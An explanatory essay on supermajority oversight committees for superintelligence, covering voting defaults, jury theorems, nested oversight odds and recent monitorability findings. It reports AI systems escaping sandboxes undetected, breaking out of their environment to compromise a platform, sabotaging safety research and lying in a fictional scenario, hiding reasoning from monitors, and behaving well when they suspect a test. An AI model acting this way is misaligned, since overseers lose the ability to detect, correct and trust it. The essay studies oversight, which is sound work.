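# Can a supermajority of human overseers keep control of a superintelligence, and does it depend on how fast AI improves?

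## The arrangement and the question

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Under a supermajority rule, a group of people would decide what such a system may do, and the gravest decisions would need well over half of the group's votes. Supporters want the rule for an early period, while people find out how far they can trust the system. Critics doubt that the group would control the system for long, especially if the AI improved within weeks or months.

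The proposal has no founding text. Its parts come from scenarios, draft treaties, voting theory and research on supervising AI, often written for other purposes.

### A committee of fifteen

In an example arrangement, fifteen overseers hold the formal right to permit, stop or change what the AI does. They vote on whether the system runs at all, what goals it should pursue, and what powers it has, such as access to the internet, money, laboratories and the training of its own successor. With a two-thirds threshold, a proposal needs ten votes to pass, so any six members form a blocking minority. The rules also need a default that determines whether the AI keeps running or stops when no proposal gets ten votes.

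Two published designs come fairly close to this. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, an Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down a suspect system and later grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the US President. The committee must approve any change to the "Spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any one of them to enlist it against the rest. The other design, *Article III* of a draft treaty, provides for an Executive Council to help prevent a superintelligence rather than run one. It would have fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members spread across regions.

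### Superintelligence and takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about how to control such a machine. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn later argued in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that institutions might need to act far faster than states now negotiate and ratify treaties. That speed may be hard to reach under a supermajority rule, which is meant to make some actions difficult.

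Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes weeks or months, moderate if it takes one to three years, and slow if it takes longer.

As of December 2026, no AI system is a superintelligence. But AI agents, programs that carry out many-step work on their own, can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined research tasks of a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase.

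People still steer the work at OpenAI. Over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and staff choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of their intended environment in the summer and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is decent evidence that people can control today's systems, but little evidence that they could control a system that can anticipate a pause.

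### Misaligned and corrigible systems

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or overseers intended. This can happen even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the result. In *AI 2027*, for example, training rewards a model for success at difficult tasks, but developers can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Outside that range, an answer that merely looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one, so the model becomes good at looking honest.

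Nobody has a reliable remedy that would scale to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from much the same judgment and proposes a halt.

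If overseers cannot be sure of a system's goals, they will want it to be corrigible, that is, willing to let them correct it, change it or shut it down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out how strange this property would be in a superintelligence, which would have to accept constraints it could overcome. The system might genuinely value staying correctable, but instilling that value is itself the alignment problem. Engineers might make escape impossible however clever the system is, but no one has demonstrated how to do that for a system so capable. Or the system might be unable to escape, but then it is hard to call it a superintelligence.

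### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the right to decide. Overseers have effective control when their decisions rest on their own judgment and take effect. A committee can lose effective control without any change to its rules, because either condition can fail. If the fifteen overseers approve everything because the only briefing they can follow is one the AI wrote, their votes count but rest on the AI's judgment. If they vote to shut the system down while it runs the security of its own data centre, it might be able to block the shutdown.

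*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the AI Futures Project, uses the analogy of a child king who leaves the running of his kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, you would need to study the vizier's mind rather than the king's.

The essay distinguishes two ways of giving up control:

- A trust handoff is the point after which AI systems could take over if they chose to, so that humans depend on their good conduct.
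- A decision handoff is the point after which AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if humans still sign them.

The gap between the two handoffs can be long. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the AIs seize power, the trust handoff happens around September 2027, but chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders for several months afterwards, and the AIs keep obeying them. Any date for a handoff is approximate, and the essay treats both handoffs as matters of degree. One commenter on the draft objected that a company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed off trust to them.

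In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize academic and policy writers for often conflating oversight with control. They use "control" only for operational action before or during an event. In that sense, a committee's vote becomes control only when somebody carries it out.

The human-governed period is the early phase in which the overseers, rather than the AI, have the final say on important decisions. The control window is the time during which the overseers keep effective control, and it can end while their committee still meets regularly.

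### Long enough for what?

How long the control window needs to last depends on what the overseers need to do during it. There are at least three possibilities, and a window long enough for one may be far too short for another.

A window passes the **correction test** if it is long enough to detect and correct a dangerous system. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, researchers notice that a system called Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add noise to it, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. After the committee votes to slow down, the researchers cut off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, question the copies separately, and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and train a more transparent replacement. All of this takes roughly a month. The story is fictional, and the evidence turns up in time, but it shows that even a short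 window could pass this test if the warning signs come early and people act on them.

The **learning test** is whether humans keep control long enough to learn how to make the system's successors trustworthy. Agent-4's replacement is easier to read but still misaligned, so the humans have caught Agent-4 without yet knowing how to build a trustworthy system. Passing the test requires knowledge that still holds for more capable systems, which may take a long time to gain. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour generalises to new situations, and thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. If that is right, the overseers would need help from the kind of system they are trying to check.

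Under the **handover test**, the overseers must keep control long enough to make a considered choice about handing over authority. The AI's honesty would not settle this choice. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares it to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal might still have different values or a taste for risk, and take the organisation in a direction the board did not want. The choice also has to be the overseers' own. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of a "super-persuader", a system able to argue almost any person or group into almost any position. A unanimous vote to hand over power would mean very little if such a system had been able to influence the voters, so they suggest that consent might be valid only if the humans had a qualified AI adviser of their own.

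### Two opposed arguments

The case that early human rule buys time and experience can be put like this:

1. Developers cannot read a new system's goals off its design, so some faults will show only when they study the system at work.
2. A supermajority rule stops a small faction from widening the system's powers or rewriting its goals by itself.
3. While the rule holds, people can observe the system, correct it and use it for safety research.
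4. What they learn carries over to more capable systems.
5. The control window lasts long enough for them to learn it.
6. Therefore early human rule leaves people better placed to correct AI systems, and to decide about handing over authority, than an immediate handover would.

Recent history gives the third premise some support. Pachocki notes that concrete advances in alignment have mostly come from work on more capable models. One is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki wants developers to keep building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, one step at a time. The same essay also gives reason to doubt the fourth premise. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that it can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning,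 and they have become much smarter even when they don't write their reasoning out, so lessons from one generation of models may well not apply to the next.

The opposing argument can grant most of this. Its target is the fifth premise:

1. Overseers control a system only as far as they can judge its conduct and enforce their decisions.
2. Both abilities shrink as the capability gap widens, that gap being how far the AI's ability exceeds that of its overseers, including the tools they use.
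3. In a fast takeoff the gap becomes very wide within weeks or months.
4. Human deliberation and human institutions do not speed up to match.
5. A misaligned system that understands its situation will behave well until correction can no longer reach it.
6. Therefore, in a fast takeoff, overseers soon hold formal control only, whatever threshold they vote by.

Rost's comparison with central banks gives the best support for the first two premises. Legislators with some economists on their staff can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its governors and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. When a system is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on the same ability to assess its performance independently, so the checks weaken together. Rost is writing about an AI that holds a limited public office, which is not quite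 the committee's situation, but there too human institutions keep the power to override and dissolve it. These failures arise even if the AI is trying to fulfil its mandate, so the argument does not require a malicious AI. The fifth premise makes the problem worse, but the argument does not depend on it.

The main source for the fourth premise is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. They imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. *AI 2027*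 describes an even faster pace, with copies of Agent-4 thinking so fast that they would do about a year of work between a committee's weekly meetings.

The second premise looks the most open to dispute. Other AI systems could help overseers check a superintelligence's work, and Rost acknowledges research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI advisers might help a good deal, but that the speed of human brains would still slow decisions.

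Both arguments could be sound. The sceptical conclusion applies only to fast takeoffs, so a supporter who expects a slow one can accept it and still support the arrangement. The speed is also partly a policy choice, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

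## What a supermajority rule does

The US Congress needs a two-thirds vote to override a President's veto, and in the late 1990s nearly a third of American states required a vote of between three-fifths and three-quarters of the legislature to raise taxes. If the votes fall short, the veto stands and taxes stay where they are. Such rules usually make the status quo the default. But Goodin and List point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003) that whoever writes the rule can make any outcome the default, and that the default can win even if nobody votes for it.

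A rule that two-thirds of an AI's overseers must agree is incomplete unless it specifies whether they must agree to stop the AI or to let it continue. Under a stop rule, the AI keeps running unless two-thirds vote to stop it. Under a continue rule, its permission to run expires at set intervals, such as every week, unless two-thirds vote to renew it. On a committee of fifteen, a blocking minority of six can therefore keep the AI running under a stop rule and halt it under a continue rule.

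The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* could have opposite results under a stop rule and a continue rule. The committee at that point consists of company leaders and several government employees, and the scenario does not give a voting threshold. Suppose it needed seven votes out of ten. Under a stop rule, the six members who want to slow down are one vote short, and Agent-4 carries on at full speed. Under a continue rule, the four who want to press on are three votes short, and Agent-4 halts.

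The default also decides who benefits from weak evidence. The researchers who want to stop Agent-4 have several warning signs but no proof. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Under the stop rule, they need to persuade only four of the ten members with this argument. Under the continue rule, the argument is poor because they need to persuade seven members that Agent-4 is safe enough to run, and inconclusive evidence doesn't show that.

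It would be convenient if a minority could block both a reckless continuation and a needless halt. Goodin and List prove that this is impossible unless the committee accepts deadlock. Take a committee of *n* members whose rule always produces a decision, except perhaps when the votes split evenly. If any group of *k*₁ members can block one outcome and any group of *k*₂ can block the other, then *k*₁ + *k*₂ must be at least *n*. In a committee of fifteen, if six members can block a halt, it takes at least nine to block a continuation. (With a threshold of ten, it takes ten.)

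A symmetrical rule avoids this problem by requiring a supermajority for either outcome and leaving the matter open without one. Goodin and List give the example of a mild drug. The state might license the drug only if it is 90% certain that the drug works, ban it only if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it as a folk remedy. Similarly, an AI committee could require ten votes to widen a system's powers and ten to shut it down, and otherwise leave its powers unchanged. That would work well for a system that is safe with its present powers. If the system is already dangerous, though, the rule works like a stop rule, because the system keeps running unless ten members vote to shut it down.

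### Fifteen overseers and ten votes

Suppose a dangerous system comes before the fifteen overseers, and each recognises the danger with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them recognise it is the binomial sum

P(X ≥ *k*) = Σ C(15, *j*) × 0.7^*j* × 0.3^(15−*j*), for *j* from *k* to 15,

where C(15, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* overseers out of fifteen. A stop rule needs *k* = 10, which gives 72%. Under a continue rule, six refusals are enough to halt the system, so *k* = 6, which gives 99.6%.

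The same calculation gives the rate of false alarms. If the system is safe and each overseer wrongly refuses 20% of the time, six or more will refuse in about 6.1% of votes. With weekly votes, that makes about three needless halts a year.

| Rule | Votes that halt the AI | Chance of halting a dangerous AI if each overseer spots the danger 70% of the time | The same, at 50% | Needless halts a year if each wrongly refuses 20% of the time |
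|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes to stop | 10 | 72% | 15% | 0.006 |
| Simple majority | 8 | 95% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Ten votes to continue | 6 | 99.6% | 85% | 3.2 |

Three halts a year, each lasting until the next weekly vote, would stop the system for about three weeks in total, which may be tolerable. The number of halts depends heavily on how often overseers wrongly refuse. If each does so 10% of the time, there is one needless halt every eight or nine years. At 30%, there are more than fourteen a year, and a company with a rival two months behind probably wouldn't keep the rule for long. In practice, mistakes would also cluster, because an overseer who is wrongly alarmed one week will probably still be alarmed the next, so halts would be fewer but longer.

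The simple majority does surprisingly well here, catching the dangerous system 95% of the time at the higher level of skill and halting a safe one less than once in four years. But when the overseers are no better than a coin toss at spotting danger, the committee is no better either.

Raising the threshold makes the choice of default matter more. With fifteen overseers, a three-quarters rule requires twelve votes. If it takes twelve votes to stop the AI, the chance of halting the dangerous system falls from 72% to 30%. If it takes twelve votes to continue, the chance rises above 99.9%, but needless halts increase to about eighteen a year. Asking for a higher threshold without specifying the default could therefore make the arrangement much safer or much more dangerous.

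These figures are for a single vote, and a committee that misses a danger can vote again. If the two votes were independent, a stop rule that works 72% of the time would catch the danger within two votes 92% of the time. Overseers who spot the danger only half the time would need about a month of weekly votes to reach roughly even odds of catching it. A month may not matter much in a slow takeoff, but it could be most of the time available in a fast one.

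### Does a larger committee help?

The classic reason to trust a group's vote over an individual's is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each member independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 15 is right 79% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

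*A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules* (Fey, 2001) shows that under a supermajority rule, the average member of a large group needs a chance of being right that exceeds the share of votes required, rather than one half. As the group grows, the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty if the members' average is above that share and zero if it is below. Groups only slightly above it can still often fail to reach the correct decision. In Fey's example, a hundred voters who are each right 67.3% of the time reach the correct decision by a two-thirds vote only 57.5% of the time.

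This means that adding overseers can make a committee less likely to vote to stop when there is danger. If each overseer spots the danger 60% of the time, a committee of 15 gets the 10 votes it needs to stop in 40% of cases. A committee of 150 that needs 100 votes gets them in about 6% of cases.

Fey counts failing to reach a decision as being as bad as reaching a wrong one. This fits a stop rule when the AI is dangerous, but not a continue rule, where failing to decide halts the system. Under a two-thirds continue rule, a large committee will halt a dangerous system if its members spot the danger more than a third of the time, and will leave a safe system running if they wrongly refuse less than a third of the time. Overseers who spot danger 60% of the time and wrongly refuse 20% of the time meet both conditions. On this arithmetic, a very large committee with a continue rule would be best.

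The arithmetic depends on the overseers making independent mistakes, and they probably wouldn't. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair and may draw the same wrong conclusion. If you know a defendant is guilty and ten jurors have already voted to acquit, you can guess that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh will probably acquit too. Condorcet's theorem assumes that once you know whether the defendant is guilty, the first ten votes don't help you predict the eleventh.

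In their model, jurors learn about the facts only through shared evidence, which can be misleading, and each juror may misread it. Adding jurors averages out the misreadings but does not improve the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

The fifteen overseers are in much the same position if they all work from one file. Suppose the file points the right way 80% of the time, and each overseer reads it correctly 70% of the time. When the file is misleading, an overseer spots the danger only by misreading it. The chance of halting a dangerous system falls from 72% to 58% under the stop rule, and from 99.6% to 85% under the continue rule. In a very large committee, both rules end up at 80%, the reliability of the file. (The small committee with a continue rule does slightly better than its evidence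 only because a few lucky misreadings can be enough to halt the system.)

The model also affects how much evidence a vote provides. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each overseer is right 70% of the time in either case. If their judgments are independent, a 6–4 vote for danger raises the probability of danger to 84%. If they all worked from the file that is right 80% of the time, the same vote raises it only to 71%, and even a unanimous vote cannot raise it above 80%. A 71% chance of danger still seems like ample reason to slow down, but a rule that requires seven votes to stop the system would leave it running.

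A committee that insisted on being 95% sure before stopping the AI would therefore never stop it on that file. Dietrich and List make the same point about "reasonable doubt" in criminal trials, saying that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not be enough to convict.

A committee probably gains more from separate evidence than from extra members. Condorcet's assumptions fit better when each member sees different evidence, and overseers could get closer to that by commissioning tests from teams that don't share data or methods. A single briefing is a weak basis for a decision, especially if the AI wrote it.

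The jury theorems also assume that there is a correct answer and that members vote for the answer they believe is correct. An executive whose company would lose money from a halt might vote against it despite believing it was right. Some of the committee's questions also have no factual answer, so competence at spotting dangerous systems would not settle them. In *AI 2027*, for example, the members wonder whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans.

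### Guarding against a few people

If a simple majority performs so well on the numbers, the main reason left for a committee to want a supermajority is the fear that a few people will seize the AI for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Some of the dangers it discusses would arrive before anyone had an aligned superintelligence to help with them. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. If so, the committee needs to adopt its voting rule early, before any faction is strong enough to refuse it.

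*AI 2027* describes how a chief executive might seize power. If the Spec tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation of AIs secretly loyal to the chief executive. The scenario suggests that this would probably be legal, so training the AI to obey the law might not prevent it. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until secretly loyal systems were running offices, factories and armies. By November 2027 in the story, a few members of the new leadership are fantasising about taking over the world. Some hold back because they worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them.

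A high threshold for changing the AI's goals makes a plot to change them harder, since the plotter has to recruit many more people, any of whom might talk. The Oversight Committee's rule for approving the Spec goes further by requiring sign-off from the full committee. The committee also uses the Spec to tell the AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change their successors' goals.

If "full" means unanimous, each of the committee's members, by then ten to twenty people, has a veto. Even if each member independently approved a good change 95% of the time, a good change would pass only about 60% of the time with ten members and 36% with twenty. A flaw in the Spec could remain because one member objected to the repair or benefited from the flaw.

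The second reason for a supermajority is to prevent hasty changes. Goodin and List mention economists who recommend supermajority rules for central banks, so that governors stick to long-term aims rather than give in to short-term temptations. An AI's goals seem a good candidate for the same protection, because a committee that could rewrite them with a one-vote majority might do so during a crisis.

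A supermajority rule also makes deadlock more likely. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a rule requires more people to agree, the risk that a decision will harm those who opposed it falls, but what they called decision costs rise, including the time and bargaining needed to win over the last few holdouts. The best threshold minimizes the two combined, so it should differ from one kind of decision to another. On that reasoning, rewriting the goals of a superintelligence should need many votes, because it could do enormous harm to those outvoted and can usually wait, whereas an emergency halt should need few, because it often can't wait and does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

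A group can get around even a well-chosen threshold by changing who votes. Suppose the fifteen overseers need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to change the AI's goals but can expel a member by simple majority. Eight members could expel three opponents and would then hold two-thirds of the remaining twelve seats. Adding or removing members and amending the rules therefore need at least as high a threshold as the decisions the rules protect.

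The other gap is that the rule protects committee members from one another but doesn't protect the public from the committee. In the 2028 election in *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee includes the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposition, and it controls the AI, which is the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee gives both parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. *AI 2027* treats this arrangement as unstable, because the committee must eventually surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to keep it. A faction that wanted to keep it might purge or overrule the members who objected. A two-thirds rule makes that harder for a small faction, but if ten of fifteen members agree to seize power, they have enough votes to do it.

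### Proposed voting bodies

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the most detailed voting rules. It proposes that a group of countries build AGI together and then build superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls these specifics "almost certainly off-base", but they are concrete enough to check.

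The model is Intelsat, the international body that set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and an American company managed it for the first fifteen years. In "Intelsat for AGI", votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

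Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its specification, and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Anyone with enough computing power could run a model whose weights had been released. The aim is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

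The second condition matters because a two-thirds threshold alone might not constrain the United States. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also lets companies buy shares but gives them no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could meet the threshold alone, which the supermajority rule was meant to prevent.

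Deployment works like a continue rule, since a new model isn't released until two-thirds agree. Enforcement works the other way, because the draft treaty counts enforcing the project's own agreements as a major decision, so action against a member that broke them would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any action against itself. Forethought's plan for American defection relies instead on data centre kill switches that leaders of all the founding members can use, and on encrypted weights that need two-thirds of those members to unlock.

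A national project could use a different mix. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development, without taking a view on whether it should. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any increase in a system's permissions. At formal checkpoints, the project could continue only after making the case that the next stage was safe. Between checkpoints, both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

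This makes it hard to give the system more power and easy to stop it, which is close to what the voting arithmetic supports. Choosing technical experts should also raise the average competence that Fey's result depends on, although experts who all read the same test results would still share blind spots. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative argues the case of a worried engineer who wants to stay anonymous. This channel could bring the board evidence that was missing from its regular reports.

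## Whether overseers can judge a system more capable than they are

Most people would need a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can check that 89 × 97 is the answer. A mathematical proof may likewise take years to find, but once its author has written out every step, a reader or a fairly simple computer program can check the steps one at a time. The checker can be far less capable than the author, because whether a step is valid doesn't depend on how clever the person who wrote it is.

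If all of a superintelligence's work came in this form, the fifteen overseers could supervise it by asking for a proof with each answer. But much of its work would be harder to check. A ten-year economic plan has no steps that are simply valid or invalid. In open-ended research, overseers could repeat an experiment and still not know whether it was the right one to run, or what the system had left out. If the system advised a government to sign a treaty, the results would take years to appear, and nobody would ever see how the alternative would have turned out.

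People who use today's AI already face a milder version of this problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to check against, and that AI systems make errors in patterns that people miss when they review the output.

Deliberate concealment makes checking harder still. Suppose an honest system makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reports. Overseers who read fifty reports closely have a 92% chance of coming across at least one. But a system hiding a single flaw can put it in a report that they are unlikely to read closely. Whether they find it then depends on how well they detect flaws compared with how well the system hides them.

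### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They rate both sides in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. If the gap is the system's rating minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

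An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, which falls to 9% at 400 points lower and 1% at 800. An overseer rated 400 points higher wins 91% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which can differ considerably from general ability. Engels and colleagues propose a relationship between the two. Below some minimum level of general ability, *g*₁, skill is flat because a player who cannot follow the game gains nothing from being slightly cleverer. A toddler, for example, loses every game of chess. Between *g*₁ and a higher level, *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line, by α points for each extra point of general ability. Above *g*₂, skill is flat again because the player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligences would draw every time.

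The upper plateau helps overseers. If a task limits how well anyone can deceive, a superintelligence gains no advantage from having far more ability than it needs to reach that limit. Checking a formal proof is close to that case, but judging a ten-year plan probably isn't. The lower plateau is a problem for overseers who cannot follow a question at all, such as politicians choosing between two designs for the system's successor. A month of briefings would not improve their judgment unless it gave them the minimum understanding the task requires.

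Between the plateaus, the outcome depends on how much each side's performance improves with extra ability. When two language models argued opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker model, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In a game about finding hidden flaws in computer code, extra ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than the side looking for it, although among the flaws that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should give the overseer a head start and reward extra ability in the overseer more than in the system.

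### Chains of overseers

A committee could check a superintelligence indirectly, through a chain of AIs. People would check an AI slightly more capable than they are, use it once they trust it to check a more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let weaker judges check the work of stronger AI systems. The humans in *AI 2027* rely on such a chain after they shut down Agent-4. They can read the reasoning of a system called Safer-2, but not that of its successor, Safer-3. Safer-2 can read Safer-3's reasoning, and each later system checks its own successor.

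Every link has to succeed, because a misaligned system that passes one check does the checking at the next. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is therefore the product of the chances at each link. If each of ten links succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each link would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Adding links also makes each one easier, because each checker faces a smaller gap. Whether this makes up for multiplying more probabilities together depends on the overseer's head start. The table applies the formula to evenly spaced links and assumes that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. With a head start of 400 points, an overseer as capable as the system would win 91% of the time.

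| Total gap in general ability | Overseer's head start | One link | Two links | Six links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 9% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 44% |
| 1,200 | None | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 1% | 6% | 19% |

Without a head start, longer chains do worse, because even a checker as capable as the system it checks wins only half the time. With a head start, a chain of six links raises the overseers' chance of success across a 1,200-point gap from 1% to 19%, so they still usually fail.

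Engels and colleagues applied their own version of this calculation to four games played between language models. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. That is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked one of the two sides at random would be right about half the time. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden enemy, 10.0% in the search for flawed code, and 9.4% in a simulation of a company trying to contain its AI. Rates fell further against stronger systems.

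Other dangerous technologies face much stricter standards. US regulators, for example, want core damage at a nuclear reactor to happen less than once in 10,000 years. By the Elo formula, an overseer would need a rating 1,600 points above the system's to fail only once in 10,000 checks.

The exact rates deserve limited weight because no humans played and nothing real was at stake. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, so their measure partly reflects likeability. Debate also works only if the debaters really oppose each other, and two copies of a capable system might cooperate to mislead the judge. Nobody knows how many points would separate a committee from a superintelligence. The multiplication is more certain than the rates because every link has to hold.

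### Newer systems are harder to monitor

The models in those games included GPT-4o and others of its generation. Newer evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, suggests that some kinds of detection have since become harder. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability, one of the institute's concerns, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model.

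UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which a monitor would then be unable to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take the same student about six minutes.

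In another test, UK AISI had models try to leave a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

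In the 2025 containment game, by contrast, more capable models were no better at escaping. The two results can't be compared directly, because the earlier models only described their plans to a narrator, while the newer ones had to act. If anything, that difference makes the newer result more relevant to a committee.

Monitoring still catches a lot. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Models have become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. However, UK AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

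### Systems that suspect a test

Overseers also need to know whether a system that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

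None of this proves deception, since a trustworthy system might notice that a situation looks artificial and carry on as usual. But an untrustworthy system that noticed would have a reason to behave well, so overseers could no longer use good behaviour to tell the two apart. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a system that is both deceptive and aware of being tested could appear benign until developers deploy it.

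A test can provide much less evidence about a system that suspects it is being tested. Suppose overseers think that a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy system always passes their test. An untrustworthy one always passes if it suspects a test, and otherwise fails 90% of the time. If an untrustworthy system never suspects a test, a pass raises the probability that the system is trustworthy from 50% to 91%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

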